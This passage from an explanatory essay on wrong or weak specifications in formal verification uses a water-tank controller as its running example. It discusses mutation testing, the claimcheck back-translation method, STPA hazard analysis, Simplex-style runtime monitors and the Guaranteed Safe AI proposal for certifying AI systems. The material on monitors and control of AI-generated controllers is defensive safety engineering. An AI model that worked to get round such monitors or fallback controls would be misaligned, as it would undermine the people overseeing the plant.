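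They ran their tool, which can make 40 kinds of change, on 794 programs. They examined 284 of the surviving bugs by hand and found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines. The yield is low partly because some changes do not alter what the program does, and a person has to rule these out.

*Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026) applies the method to hardware designs. Its system sends the surviving bugs back to the language model so that it can strengthen its properties. The original design serves as the standard, so if it is wrong, each round could fit the properties more closely to the error, much as models wrote contracts to match faulty C programs.

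Planted bugs expose the tank specification that doesn't require water to be supplied, because a program that never opens the valve passes. They don't expose the misread 90 per cent limit. If a tester changes the limit in the program from 90 to 91 per cent of the height, the proof fails, so the specification looks strict. Planted bugs also miss the jammed float unless the tester plants faults in the sensors as well as the code. Vacuity checks have similar limits, and a survey quoted in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) calls the two techniques essentially the same.

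To catch a wrong specification, as opposed to a weak one, a checker must compare it with the original requirement. But a reader who has just seen "sort a list" expects the formula to describe sorting. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) therefore have one model translate the formal specification back into English without seeing the requirement, and another model compare the two English texts. In one case the requirement was to remove the front element of an array, but the blind translation described an array without its last element, which made the mismatch clear.

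The test used 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements. About a third of the statements had harmless rewrites, so that a model could not score well by spotting edits. On the Dafny contracts, the method caught 94.5 per cent of the 182 wrong ones, all of which had passed the verifier, and raised false alarms on about 8 per cent of the right ones. If one contract in ten were wrong, a little over half the alarms would be real, and fewer than one in a hundred of the contracts that raised no alarm would be wrong.

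The wrong examples were deliberate edits to textbook problems and competition mathematics, and these errors are probably easier to spot than a model's own misreadings. In a variant where the comparing model was also given the formal text, the advantage over a single prompt with good instructions nearly disappeared for the strongest model. Still, of the remedies here, this one seems best suited to the misread tank limit, because "The valve shuts at 90 per cent of the height" noticeably differs from an instruction about volume. If the instruction says only "90 per cent full", the comparing model could make the same guess as the engineer.

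### Starting from the losses

None of the methods so far looks for jammed floats, because they all start from a text. Hazard analysis starts from the harm. Leveson developed a form of it called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which is meant for systems in which every component may work as specified and an accident still happens. The analysts proceed in four steps:

1. List the losses to avoid, and the states of the system that could lead to them.
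2. Draw the control structure: who or what commands what, and which feedback comes back.
3. For each command, ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. For each dangerous case, work out why a controller might behave that way.

For the tank, the loss is a flood and the dangerous command is holding the valve open when the tank is nearly full. In the fourth step, analysts look for reasons the controller might do that. One possible reason is that its level reading is too low, and that reading comes only from the float. Analysts can thus identify the float as a problem without having listed float failures beforehand. They then add a requirement, perhaps for a second sensor.

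The STPA Handbook, published by Leveson and John Thomas in 2018, reports that in comparisons with older methods, STPA found all the accident scenarios that those methods found and many more, often involving software. It also reports that in some cases only STPA found the cause of a real accident that the analysts did not know about. This favourable evidence comes from the method's developers, and it does not show that an analysis is ever complete.

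Asking the right question can still lead to the wrong answer. Boeing considered that MCAS might move the stabiliser when it shouldn't, but judged this acceptable because of its assumption about pilots.

STPA produces long lists, so it suits a language model. In 2023 Yi Qi, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues used ChatGPT to help analyse an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. They concluded that ChatGPT alone was not reliable enough, but that a carefully designed collaboration between ChatGPT and a person might do better than human experts. Models have improved greatly since. A model that lists hazards for an expert to review does less damage when it is wrong than one that writes the only specification, because the expert can strike out a bad suggestion. An omission is harder to notice, particularly if the expert starts from the model's list.

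### A monitor that runs alongside

Some errors will get through, so engineers often add a small, separate program or circuit that monitors the plant and takes over when it nears a dangerous state. Lui Sha described a version called the Simplex architecture in 2001. A complex controller runs the plant, and a decision rule switches to a simple, thoroughly checked controller while that controller can still keep the plant safe. Only the simple controller and the rule need strong guarantees, so the complex controller could come from a language model or a neural network.

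In the tank, this could be a second float switch at 1.90 m that cuts power to a valve, which then springs shut. With the water rising a centimetre a second and the valve taking 2 seconds to close, the level stops at about 1.92 m, whatever the main program does. The switch still works when the main float jams because it does not rely on that float, whereas a monitor that read the same float would miss the rising water.

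Since 2014, the F-16 fighter has had a system that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map and pulls up if the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted. It has saved more than ten pilots. Its designers ranked doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way above preventing a collision, so it acts only at the last moment.

A monitor also has a specification, which can be wrong. The rule that kept the thrust reversers shut at Warsaw was meant to block a dangerous command. A monitor works best when the plant has a state that is always safe, such as a shut valve, and a landing aircraft has no such state.

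Safety monitors also fail to detect a machine that does nothing. More than half of the failed PLC runs that Kim and colleagues simulated broke no safety rule, so a safety monitor would not have triggered. A timer that raises an alarm when a job takes too long would catch many of these failures, including the circular wait.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, combines several of these ideas. It calls for an AI system to come with a checkable certificate built from three parts: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model, or bounds the probability that it does not. In the notation of Zave and Jackson, the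 world model is $D$ and the safety specification is close to $R$. The proposal therefore covers the step that ordinary program verification leaves out.

Critics doubt that anyone can supply the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that a proof can only be about a model, and that models of the physical world are approximations. He added that for the most serious threats, such as engineered diseases, no model is detailed enough and nobody could measure the starting conditions. Supporters reply that the model need not be exact, since it can be deliberately pessimistic and express its uncertainty as probabilities, and that an AI system may help to build it. They also point to narrower uses, such as power grids, where engineers already have good models.

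Much of the disagreement therefore comes from people having different systems in mind. A tank or a rolling mill has a few dozen relevant quantities and a long operating record, and for such plants the proposal is close to what careful control engineers already do. A robotaxi shares the road with people whose behaviour no model captures well, and its makers would struggle to write down either $R$ or $D$. Even for the tank, a certificate would have given no assurance once the float jammed.

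One method is to check the world model against measurements while the plant runs, and to switch to a safe fallback when they stop matching. The ten-second alarm line in the first section did this for the tank, but it could not distinguish a jammed float from heavy use. A working meter on the outlet would let the monitor distinguish them.
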